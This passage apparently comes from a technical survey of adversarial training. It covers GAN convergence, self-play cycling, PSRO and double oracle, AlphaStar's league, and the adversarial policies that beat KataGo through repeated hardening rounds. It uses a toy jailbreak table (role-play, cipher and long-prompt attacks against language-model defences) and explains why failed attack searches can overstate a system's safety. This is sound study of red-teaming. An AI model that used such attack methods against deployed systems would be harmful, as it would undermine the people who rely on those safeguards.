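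The learning rate must also be small enough. In the Dirac-GAN with γ below 1, simultaneous steps of size *h* converge near the equilibrium only if *h* is below 4γ, so a penalty of 0.02 requires steps smaller than 0.08. *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains that, in general, finite simultaneous steps act like continuous training on a slightly altered loss, which rewards each player for making the other's gradient larger. This can make a stable equilibrium unstable.

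### Mode collapse

Data often fall into clusters, or modes, such as the ten digits in a set of handwritten numbers. In mode collapse, the generator produces only one or a few of them. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) explains that the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to put all its output on the single image that looks most real to the discriminator. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, the generator moves its output to another, and the cycle repeats.

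Metz and colleagues trained a small GAN on eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. The generator rotated through the clusters and never covered more than one at a time. Each checkpoint is therefore badly collapsed, but a mixture of checkpoints from a full rotation would cover all eight clusters.

Their remedy, unrolling, computes each generator update against the discriminator as it would be several training steps later, including how it would change in response to the generator's update. With ten steps of look-ahead, the generator soon covered all eight clusters. They also tried a dataset with 1,000 modes, one for each combination of three handwritten digits. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, ten steps of look-ahead raised the average number of modes covered from 31 to 327. When it was half the generator's size, the number rose from 628 to 817. Doubling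 the discriminator's size therefore increased coverage more than the look-ahead did.

### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, address collapse and non-convergence together. They trace collapse to the usual loss, which scores real and generated images separately, so the generator can do well by moving all its images just past a single boundary. Their model, R3GAN, uses an existing alternative called the relativistic loss, which compares each generated image with a real one:

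*f*(*D*(generated) − *D*(real)).

Earlier work had shown that the relativistic loss has no local minima in which the generator drops modes, but gradient training may still fail to reach the minimum. Huang and colleagues prove this by using the loss in the Dirac-GAN. The real data point scores 0, so the loss becomes *f*(ψθ), which differs from the original Dirac-GAN loss only by a constant. The gradients are therefore the same, and training still orbits endlessly. They then prove that adding either R1 or R2 restores local convergence.

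Their experiments on the 1,000-mode dataset show that training can still diverge in practice despite a local convergence guarantee. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the usual and the relativistic loss. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not stop the relativistic version from diverging, even though the theorem covers it. Generated images start out far from real ones, so a penalty at the real images barely constrains the discriminator at the generated ones. With both penalties, training was stable, and the usual loss covered 693 modes while the relativistic loss covered all 1,000.

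Huang and colleagues measure image quality with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), where lower is better. A pretrained classifier converts each real and generated image into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two sets of features are in their means and covariances.

| Dataset | R3GAN | Earlier GAN | StyleGAN-XL (discriminator uses ImageNet features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ), 256 pixels | 2.75 | 3.78 (StyleGAN2) | 2.19 |
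| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.96 | 2.42 (StyleGAN2 with augmentation) | 1.85 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 2.09 | 4.06 (BigGAN-deep) | 1.52 |

Most of this improvement came from the network design rather than the loss. In a shorter comparison on faces, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52, which rose to 12.46 when Huang and colleagues removed its many special tricks. The new loss lowered the score to 11.65, and a modern network design lowered it further to 7.05. Stability mattered mainly because it let them change the network without breaking training.

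That stability does not automatically carry over to other networks. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) uses the same loss with approximate versions of both penalties, but enlarging the model often made training diverge. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the network's width solved this, and the largest model reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 pixels.

*Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also combined the relativistic loss with both penalties, but on a standard transformer, training diverged at every penalty strength tried, with FIDs above 170. Adding a term that keeps each output close to its input noise brought the FID down to about 54 after the same amount of training. Longer training with refinements brought this model, their smallest, to 3.05, and a model about five times its size reached 2.38. According to Lin and colleagues,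 infinitely many ways of turning noise into images match the data equally well, so the generator keeps moving between them unless the extra term favours one.

### What does a fooled discriminator show?

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that even if training ends with a discriminator that can only guess, the generator may produce only a limited set of images. If a generator reproduces only a random sample of about *p*/ε² real images, ignoring constants and logarithms, then with high probability no discriminator with *p* parameters can separate it from the full distribution by more than ε. Networks with *p* parameters can differ in only so many ways, so for all of them, the average score on a large enough sample is close to the average over the full distribution. Showing the discriminator more real images does not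 help, because the limit comes from its size.

These numbers are large for modern networks. The discriminator in R3GAN's face experiments has about 23 million parameters, which for ε = 0.1 gives 2.3 billion images. That is a tiny part of all possible images but far more than the roughly 1.3 million in ImageNet. The theorem therefore does not imply that a GAN will memorise a few thousand pictures, but it does mean that a generator can fool the discriminator without having full diversity.

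The same reasoning gives a positive result that doesn't require convergence. With about *p*/ε² training images, the best discriminator's advantage on those images is within ε of its advantage on the full distributions. Arora and colleagues prove this for every generator produced during a training run. A developer could therefore test any checkpoint by training a new discriminator against it as hard as possible. The run's own discriminator isn't enough for this test because it may be flat at that checkpoint, as in the Dirac-GAN. The result is weak for large networks, since with 1.3 million images and ε = 0.1 it covers discriminators of only about 13,000 parameters.

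### Good images without an equilibrium

Some GANs have no equilibrium to converge to. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves this for several standard losses when the generator cannot match the data. A simple example is a Wasserstein GAN, in which a high discriminator score means "real" and the discriminator's slope can be at most 1. The real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator outputs *wz* + *u*, where *z* is standard normal noise and *w* must lie between −1 and 1.

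1. The best generator has *u* = 0 and *w* = 1 (or −1, which gives the same distribution). It is centred correctly but too narrow.
2. The discriminator's best response is to score each point by its distance from zero, |*x*|, because real data are more spread out.
3. If that discriminator stays fixed, the generator gains by moving all its output to one side. With *u* = 10 its average score rises from about 0.8 to about 10.
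4. Any equilibrium of a zero-sum game must include a best generator, so this game has none.

Equilibria can exist in other mismatched cases. If the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, the best discriminator gives higher scores to samples closer to zero, and no change to the generator would improve its result.

Zero exploitability was equivalent to equilibrium in the jailbreak table because the players could use mixed strategies, but here each player is a single network. Arora and colleagues show that a large enough mixture of generators gives an approximate equilibrium, assuming each generator can concentrate its output near any chosen point.

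Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard types of GAN on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. If the GANs had been at an equilibrium, the generator's loss could not have fallen, but in all six experiments it fell rapidly and the images lost their quality completely. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) reports similar behaviour in GANs that produced realistic images. The generator's loss curved upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so the generator was not even at a local minimum.

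The images were good only while the discriminator could still adjust to the generator. When Farnia and Ozdaglar let it adjust a little before each generator update, the loss and the images changed much less. They propose judging GANs by a "proximal equilibrium", which allows for such limited adjustments. Why training so often finds good generators away from a Nash equilibrium remains an open problem, according to *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022).

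### Choosing a checkpoint by outside measurement

Developers therefore judge a GAN by its images. Lin and colleagues found that different models reach their best FID (a measure of image quality) at different points in training, and they report the earliest epoch (pass through the training data) at which each model reaches its best score. The score describes one saved generator, so it remains valid even if the run later diverges.

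FID can be misleading. A generator that copied the training set would score close to zero against that set, which is the comparison Lin and colleagues make. FID's features also come from a classifier trained on ImageNet, so a GAN whose discriminator uses ImageNet features can lower its FID without its images looking better to people. This is why Huang and colleagues list StyleGAN-XL separately. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has a slightly better FID than R3GAN but lower recall (0.47 against 0.57), an estimate of how much of the variety in the real images the generator covers.

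Counting modes measures coverage more directly, but it requires a dataset whose modes are known in advance and a classifier that recognises them. It also ignores variety within each mode. A generator that produced only 1,000 fixed images, one for each digit combination, would get a perfect score on the 1,000-mode test. People inspecting samples miss dropped modes when there are more modes than images to look at, and Metz and colleagues note that dropping the rarer modes can make the samples look better.

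All these measures describe typical output. FID usually summarises 50,000 images, so a generator that fails badly once in 10,000 will score almost the same as one that never does. That may be acceptable for making pictures, but an attacker facing a defender with the same failure rate would look for the inputs that cause those failures.

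## Why does self-play cycle, and what does a population of opponents add?

A GAN can be useful even if it fails on rare inputs, but a game-playing program faces opponents who look for its weaknesses. Developers often train such programs by self-play, in which each new version learns to beat the last. Whether this makes the program stronger overall depends on the game.

### Transitive and cyclic games

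*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a game by a function φ(*v*, *w*), which is positive when agent *v* beats agent *w*, negative when it loses and zero when they draw. In a transitive game, every agent has a rating *f*, and φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). An agent that improves against one opponent therefore improves against all others, so self-play works well. It can also work better than training against a fixed opponent. In the Elo system, used in chess, the chance of winning depends only on the rating gap, so an agent rated far above a fixed opponent wins nearly every game and learns almost nothing from another win.

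In a cyclic game, every agent's wins and losses balance out over all possible opponents. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. A self-play learner that starts with rock switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. It beats its predecessor every time but never gets better overall. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and few games are purely one or the other.

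Their disc game is a smooth version of rock-paper-scissors. Each agent is a point in a disc, here of radius 1, and φ(*v*, *w*) = *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁. For two agents on the rim, this is the sine of the angle from *v* anticlockwise to *w*, so an agent beats every rim agent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every one less than half a turn clockwise. The self-play gradient always points clockwise along the rim.

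Suppose each update moves the agent 10 degrees clockwise. The new agent beats each of the 17 versions before it, draws with the 18th, and loses to the 17 before that. After 36 updates it is back where it started. A developer who tests each new agent against the last 17 versions will see only wins. However, the agent's average result over the whole disc is always zero, and a best-responding opponent can always beat it by the maximum margin of 1.

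The only single agent that no opponent can exploit is the one at the centre, which draws with everyone. Picking at random from three agents spaced evenly around the rim works just as well, because φ is linear and their average position is the centre. As in the jailbreak table, a mixture of old versions can be optimal even though the latest version is not.

### Spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people play are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everyone. The middle is wide because mediocre players have many styles that counter one another. Near the top, skill matters more than style, so the shape narrows again.

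The middle can be extremely wide. In Go, each player can place stones on one half of the board in enough different orders to send the opponent about 1,000 bits of information before the result is settled. Each of 2^1000 strategies could therefore announce an identifying number, read the opponent's number, and look up in a shared table whether to win or lose. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle through all 2^1000 strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues use this construction to prove that such cycles exist, but its strategies lose on purpose, so the proof does not show that training will encounter these cycles.

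Their evidence about ordinary strategies comes from nine games, including Connect Four, a small version of Go and StarCraft II. For most of these, they sampled about 1,000 agents by running standard search algorithms at different depths and with different random seeds, including agents that tried to lose. They then computed an equilibrium of the agents' payoff table, grouped the agents that the equilibrium used into the first cluster, removed them, and repeated this on the rest. The largest clusters appeared at middling levels of skill. The disc game and Colonel Blotto, a resource-allocation game that theorists study, did not show this pattern. The method depends on the sample, and nobody can sample the strategies of a large game evenly.

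The hypothesis also predicts how many opponents a learner needs. Suppose the learner stores a whole cluster and accepts a new agent only if it beats every stored opponent. The new agent cannot belong to that cluster, because it would have to beat itself. It cannot come from a weaker cluster either, because the stored cluster's equilibrium mixture at least draws with every weaker agent. It must therefore be stronger. A population large enough to hold the widest cluster the learner must pass through should keep improving, and a learner that starts out stronger, for instance by imitating good human players, should need fewer opponents.

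Czarnecki and colleagues tested this with a deliberately poor learner. It started with the weakest sampled agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all nine games. Above a critical size, which varied by game, training reached the strongest agents in almost all of them. In the disc game, no population size stopped the cycling because there are no stronger strategies to reach. The prediction is hard to use in advance because finding the width of a real game would require searching its entire game tree.

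Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They collected over a billion games from two online chess servers and treated each narrow range of Elo ratings as one strategy. Cluster sizes and the number of three-way cycles both peaked at ratings of 1300 to 1700. In the same kind of simulated training on these strategies, populations of 50 or more converged, which is consistent with no cluster being much larger than 50.

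The large number of games makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Each rating range combines many people with different styles, so a cycle between ranges is not a cycle between styles. Sanjaya and colleagues also filled gaps in the payoff table with Elo predictions, which are transitive by construction. Most of the gaps were probably at the ends, because few people have very high or very low ratings, and filling them with Elo predictions would make the ends look narrow whatever their true shape.

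### Fictitious play and double oracle

If a population helps, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each stored opponent. In the jailbreak table, role-play, cipher and long prompts succeed 0, 30 and 60 per cent of the time against defence R; 60, 0 and 30 per cent against C; and 30, 60 and 0 per cent against L. The minimax value is 30 per cent.

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each side plays a best response to the average of everything the other side has played. If the defender starts with R, the attacker answers with the long prompt and the defender moves to L. Against an even mixture of R and L, cipher does best, succeeding 45 per cent of the time. Against an even mixture of long prompts and cipher, C does best. The defender has now played each defence once, and that average is optimal. In the fourth round the defender has to repeat a defence, which then makes up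 half the average, and exploitability rises to 7.5 points. Later rounds move the average less and less, and in two-player zero-sum games it converges to an equilibrium.

Fictitious play gives an obsolete strategy as much weight as a recent one. Double oracle, which Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, trace to work on robust planning in 2003, calculates the weights instead:

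1. Fill in the payoff matrix for the strategies stored so far.
2. Solve this restricted game to get an equilibrium mixture for each side.
3. Search the full game for each side's best response to the other side's mixture.
4. If neither response improves on the mixture, stop. Otherwise add the new strategies and return to step 1.

Suppose a developer has built defences R and L and knows about role-play and long prompts. The figures below are attack success rates in per cent.

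| Round | Stored defences | Stored attacks | Defender's mixture | Value of restricted game | Best attack in full game | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R, L | Role-play, long | ⅓ R, ⅔ L | 20 | 50 (cipher) | Cipher |
| 2 | R, L | All three | ⅔ R, ⅓ L | 40 | 40 | Defence C |
| 3 | All three | All three | ⅓ each | 30 | 30 | Nothing |

In round 1, both stored attacks succeed 20 per cent of the time against the defender's mixture, so the mixture looks better than the best possible defence. The search then finds cipher, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time. In round 2, the attacker's equilibrium mixture is two-thirds cipher and one-third long prompts. The attacker has no better option, but the defender could use C to cut the attacker's success rate from 40 to 10 per cent. In round 3, neither side can improve, so the loop stops at an equilibrium of the full game.

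### PSRO

Large games have too many strategies for exact calculation. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. PSRO keeps the loop but estimates the payoff matrix by playing the stored agents against each other. It trains each new response by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The developer chooses how to weight the opponents. Putting all the weight on the latest one gives plain best-response training, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues preferred to give every stored opponent at least a little weight, because an agent that trains only against the equilibrium mixture may play badly in situations that mixture never reaches. Developers usually stop after a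 fixed number of rounds or when new responses gain less than some threshold.

With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of a finite game, but it may have to add every strategy first, as it did above. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that double oracle can need exponentially many rounds in games played over several moves. For one of the two classes of game in the paper, the result assumes the algorithm breaks ties in the worst possible way.

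The difficulty arises partly because the loop chooses its opponents using only the payoffs it has already measured. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that for any such rule there are games on which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. This can happen even when the equilibrium is a single strategy that a better-informed rule would find within three iterations. Their method trains several candidate responses in each round, estimates how exploitable the best available mixture would be after adding each one, and adds the candidate with the lowest estimate.

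Measuring payoffs also takes a lot of computation, since each new strategy has to play every stored opponent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, found that these games take up most of PSRO's running time. They train against a limited window of strategies without filling in the payoff matrix, and they report lower exploitability than earlier methods that also skip it. But a developer who drops an old opponent no longer has up-to-date results against it.

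Some of a population's benefit may come simply from keeping old agents, rather than from how they are weighted. Balduzzi and colleagues compared several training methods on Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area. The final self-play agent did worst, but the population of every agent from the self-play run slightly outperformed populations trained against equal or equilibrium-weighted mixtures of earlier agents. In a related game with continuous strategies, keeping every self-play agent narrowed the gap with those populations but did not close it. The best method in both games trained each useful agent against the opponents it already beat or drew with, to make the population more varied.

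### AlphaStar's league

In the strategy game StarCraft II, two players build economies and armies while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program trained in a league, which is a growing population of frozen copies of its agents. Twelve agents, four for each of the game's three races, trained at once for 44 days, and the league grew to almost 900 players. All the agents started by imitating human games, and training penalised them for moving far from human play.

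Each race had one main agent, the kind that later played people. It spent 35 per cent of its games on self-play and 50 per cent on past players from the whole league. The remaining 15 per cent went to old versions it could no longer beat and to past exploiters, or to more self-play if there were none. Among past players, it met each opponent with probability proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is its win rate against that opponent and *p* is a positive number. With *p* = 2, an opponent it beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one it beats 90 per cent of the time, and an opponent it always beats never appears. With equal weights, the agent could have ignored a rare but effective counter-strategy, because only one opponent among hundreds would have used it.

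Each race also had a main exploiter, which looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or reached its time limit, the league stored a copy and the exploiter started again from the imitation model. Two league exploiters per race looked for strategies that would beat the whole league. Each time the league stored a copy of one, that exploiter had a 25 per cent chance of restarting. The stored copies exposed specific weaknesses for the main agents to fix, so the exploiters did not have to be good all-round players.

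Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in shorter runs on one map, with one race on both sides. The table compares ways of choosing opponents when the league contained only main agents. Elo is measured against a separate set of test agents.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
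| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play came within 21 Elo points of the best method, but it lost more often than it won against some earlier version of itself, which Elo alone would not have shown. Adding main exploiters to the best method raised its Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The whole league's score against other populations, when each side uses its best mixture, rose from 6 to 35 to 62 per cent.

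In the full run, the main agents showed little sign of cycling. Among players of one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Triples that include an exploiter would outnumber the others, but probably not by a factor of 15,000. The league's equilibrium mixture also gave most of its weight to recent players, which suggests that new agents had not forgotten how to beat old ones. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* analysed 888 agents from the final league and also placed specialised exploiters in a different group from the main agents.

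Two tests used opponents from outside the league. The main agents improved over time against 17 held-out agents that followed particular strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. The held-out agents had not trained to beat AlphaStar, so this test measures performance against a range of strategies rather than in the worst case. The final agents also won 61 of 90 games against people online and ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. They played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games do not measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people could study it and play it repeatedly.

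### What does a population certify?

At the end of a run, a developer has a payoff matrix and an equilibrium mixture of the stored defenders. If the payoffs are accurate, no stored attack succeeds against this mixture more often than the value of the restricted game, so exploitability within the stored strategies is zero, or close to zero if the mixture is only approximate. AlphaStar's developers entered single agents online, but a single agent doesn't have the mixture's guarantee and can be much easier to exploit, as in the disc game.

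The payoff matrix covers only the attacks included in it. If the search in round 1 of the worked example had missed the cipher attack, the loop would have stopped there. The developer would have reported a failure rate of 20 per cent and no exploitability, when the true figures were 50 per cent and 20 points. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point about games in general, where a strategy that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that the population has only partly discovered.

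A best-response search can extend the guarantee to the full game only if the developer can bound the gap between the attack it finds and the best attack. If the search finds an attack that succeeds *b* per cent of the time, and the best attack does at most δ points better, the worst-case failure rate is at most *b* + δ. Similarly, a search for the best defence against the attacker's mixture gives a lower bound on the minimax value. In round 1, exact searches return 50 for the attacker and 20 for the defender, so exploitability is at most 30 points. In round 3, both return 30, so exploitability is zero.

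With reinforcement learning, δ is unknown. The worst case is at least as bad as the attack the search found, so the attack gives a lower bound on exploitability, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. Bighashdel and colleagues call a profile that survives such a search a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (Nash equilibrium). Recent work has the same limitation. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) notes that exact exploitability is available only in small discrete games. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), which applies PSRO to problem-solving methods that language models devise, searches for a strong response rather than a provably optimal one.

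The results of Zhang and colleagues show how large the errors in estimated exploitability can be. On 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, their method reached an estimated exploitability of 0.046, against 0.132 for its closest rival and 0.193 for PSRO with equilibrium weights. Each figure is for the least exploitable mixture of the stored strategies. Adding strategies to the population cannot raise the true value, because the old mixture is still available. Yet the estimate for PSRO with equal weights rose from 0.200 to 0.254 between two measurements, so at least one of those two estimates must be wrong by 0.027 or more. An error of that size is over half of the 0.046 reported for the new method. The new method is probably still the best of those tested, but its true exploitability could be higher than 0.046.

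A failed search for weaknesses is more reassuring if the search was likely to find any that existed. If a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a serious weakness exists, and the search would find it 95 per cent of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. If the search would find it only 20 per cent of the time, a failed search lowers the chance to 44 per cent. Repeating the search helps less than it seems to if every run misses the same weaknesses.

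In StarCraft, such blind spots can arise because an agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft, which it doesn't yet know how to use. Reinforcement learning therefore steers it away from aircraft, even if a skilled air attack would win. Vinyals and colleagues used human games to get around this problem, but that also biased the search towards strategies that people already play. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave exploiters specific goals, and they found weaknesses much more effectively than AlphaStar's exploiters had. An agent that one set of exploiters can't beat may therefore still lose to better exploiters.

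## What happened when a Go program was hardened through nine rounds of attack?

AlphaStar's developers did not measure how well it would do against people who could study it and play it repeatedly. Researchers have run a similar test on KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mostly by self-play and plays far better than human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, although the attacker loses to amateurs.

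In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by completely surrounding them. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The attack is called "cyclic" because of the ring's shape, not because of cycling in training.

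KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts that such loops become rare among highly skilled players. The attacker is not strong all round, so the hypothesis may still hold for players who are. But KataGo's strength in ordinary games did not protect it in the worst case.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tried to fix the weakness. They expected Go to be a favourable case because KataGo is already superhuman, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and a defender could in principle become safer without losing any strength in ordinary games.

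### Three definitions of robustness

In the threat model of Tseng and colleagues, the attacker can only make legal moves. It can run the defender's neural network on any position but cannot read the network's weights. The defender stays fixed while the attacker trains.

Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Its recent networks play at a superhuman level with about 64 visits. The attackers always used 600 visits in tests, while the defenders used anything from one to 65,536 or more.

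Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways:

- **Human robustness** concerns blunders that a person would avoid. Imagine an all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's decisions to a player of ordinary skill. If that player, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately turn a loss into a win, the program is not human-robust.
- **Training-compute robustness** is the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a stated share of games, while using no more computation per move than the defender.
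- **Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly the defender's results against an attacker improve as the defender searches more.

None of the defended programs was human-robust. An amateur facing a cyclic attack would capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. Extra search didn't help enough either. To start winning against the strongest attackers, each defender needed a larger increase in search than it needed to beat a copy of itself.

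### Nine rounds

The most ambitious defence alternated between training a defender and training an attacker. It began with the original KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker, and each round had two steps:

1. The defender trained further, playing 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The self-play games were there to preserve its general ability. Training stopped when its win rate against the attacker levelled off.
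2. The attacker trained further against a frozen copy of the new defender. It usually started against a defender with little search and moved on to more search as it began to win. Training stopped when the attacker won most games at a chosen search level or the computing budget ran out.

Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds and then played every attacker against every defender. With at least 16 visits, a defender typically beat the attacker it had trained against and every earlier one. At 256 visits, it quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of those games, though it rarely reached 100 per cent. The attackers also improved, and each typically beat the defender from its own round and all earlier defenders.

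Old attacks did not start working again, so this is not cycling in the strict sense. The defenders kept their earlier gains, probably because their training data still included games from every previous round. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but the old games gave the defenders some of the benefit of training against a population of old opponents.

The successive attackers used variations of one attack. The second built a very large group inside the ring, the middle ones built small groups, and the ninth favoured a compact diamond. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks can stop them all, but the defenders learned each variation without learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues find that the defences generalised poorly from the attacks they were trained on, and that the training contained too little variety.

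The ninth defender still beat the original attacker and the eight that followed it. The next attacker, the ninth after the original, was one that no defender had trained against. It won 59 per cent of games against this defender at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Training it and all the earlier attackers took 26 per cent as much computation as training the defender.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers without access to any of the intermediate defenders. The first started from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. It still developed a cyclic attack, but one that left many of its own stones open to immediate capture (a position called "atari"). This atari attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender. The second, called the stalling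 attacker, started from the finished version of the original attacker and passed on its first few moves. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

Both were much weaker against more search, winning only 4 and 5 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. If Tseng and colleagues had tested only these two, the ninth defender would have looked fairly safe with that much search, even though the ninth attacker won most of its games there.

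Earlier rounds had also made some defenders look more robust than they were. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against the defenders from their own rounds, but the ninth attacker later beat all three defenders, even when they searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had probably got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

The hardening also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. When both programs used 4,096 visits, the ninth defender lost 66 per cent of its games to the original KataGo, though it was still superhuman.

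### Hand-made positions

KataGo's developers had already tried a simpler defence. In December 2022 they began starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, reports that KataGo's evaluation of such positions changed dramatically within two months. It suggests that these positions had been too rare in self-play for the network to learn a general rule.

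The original attacker soon stopped winning. At 32 visits, it lost all 50 test games against a network from May 2023. But after further training, it won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still using a cyclic attack.

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on such positions for a year. Tseng and colleagues trained two new attackers against that version. One, called the continuous attacker, won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with another cyclic attack. It built nearly the same shape every time, which may mean the defence had reduced the number of attacks that worked.

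The other attacker used a new method, the gift attack, and won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits. It lures KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where KataGo needs to capture one stone back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the delay lets the attacker rescue a group that had looked lost.

KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the continuous attacker's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent and the gift attacker's from 91 to 0 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained a "big" attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring. It won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

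### Was the network design to blame?

KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Such a network might use local patterns to assess whether a group is safe, and those patterns can be misleading when the group forms a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program played at about the level of top professionals, and it won two of three games against professional players.

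The original attacker, which had never played the transformer, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged a position with a ring on an 11-by-11 board, giving the losing side about an 80 per cent chance of winning. When Tseng and colleagues changed one stone to break the ring, the transformer evaluated the position correctly.

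They conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might still do better. They now mainly suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may learn a flawed way of judging groups that its games never expose. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in several other Go programs trained in a similar way.

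Other games can have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in the fighting game Street Fighter, in which a newly trained exploiter won more than half its games against the fixed policies from every training method compared.

### Defences since 2024

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network and tested it against the original cyclic attacker from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker won 24 per cent of these games, compared with 70 per cent against a purely convolutional network with the same number of layers. The combined network clearly recognises rings better, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it, and KataGo's earlier defences had also worked well against old attackers.

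KataGo has kept improving. Its update log records a larger series of networks from May 2024 and a still larger network in April 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes a new transformer version as significantly stronger in *Transformers are here*. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against any of these networks, so their resistance to a new attacker is unknown. Greater strength is weak evidence of safety here, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it grew stronger during training.

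### The cost of a new attack

Every defence failed, but the experiments measured how much compute it took to break each one. The table gives this in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of work on one V100 graphics processor. Each total includes the compute used for any earlier attackers that the new one built on.

| Defender and its visits | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | New training | Total | Total as share of defender's training |
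|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, 4,096 | Original cyclic | 97% | 2,223 | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo December 2023, 4,096 | Continuous | 65% | 1,098 | 4,476 | 13% |
| KataGo May 2024, 65,536 | Big | 56% | 293 | 3,671 | 9% |
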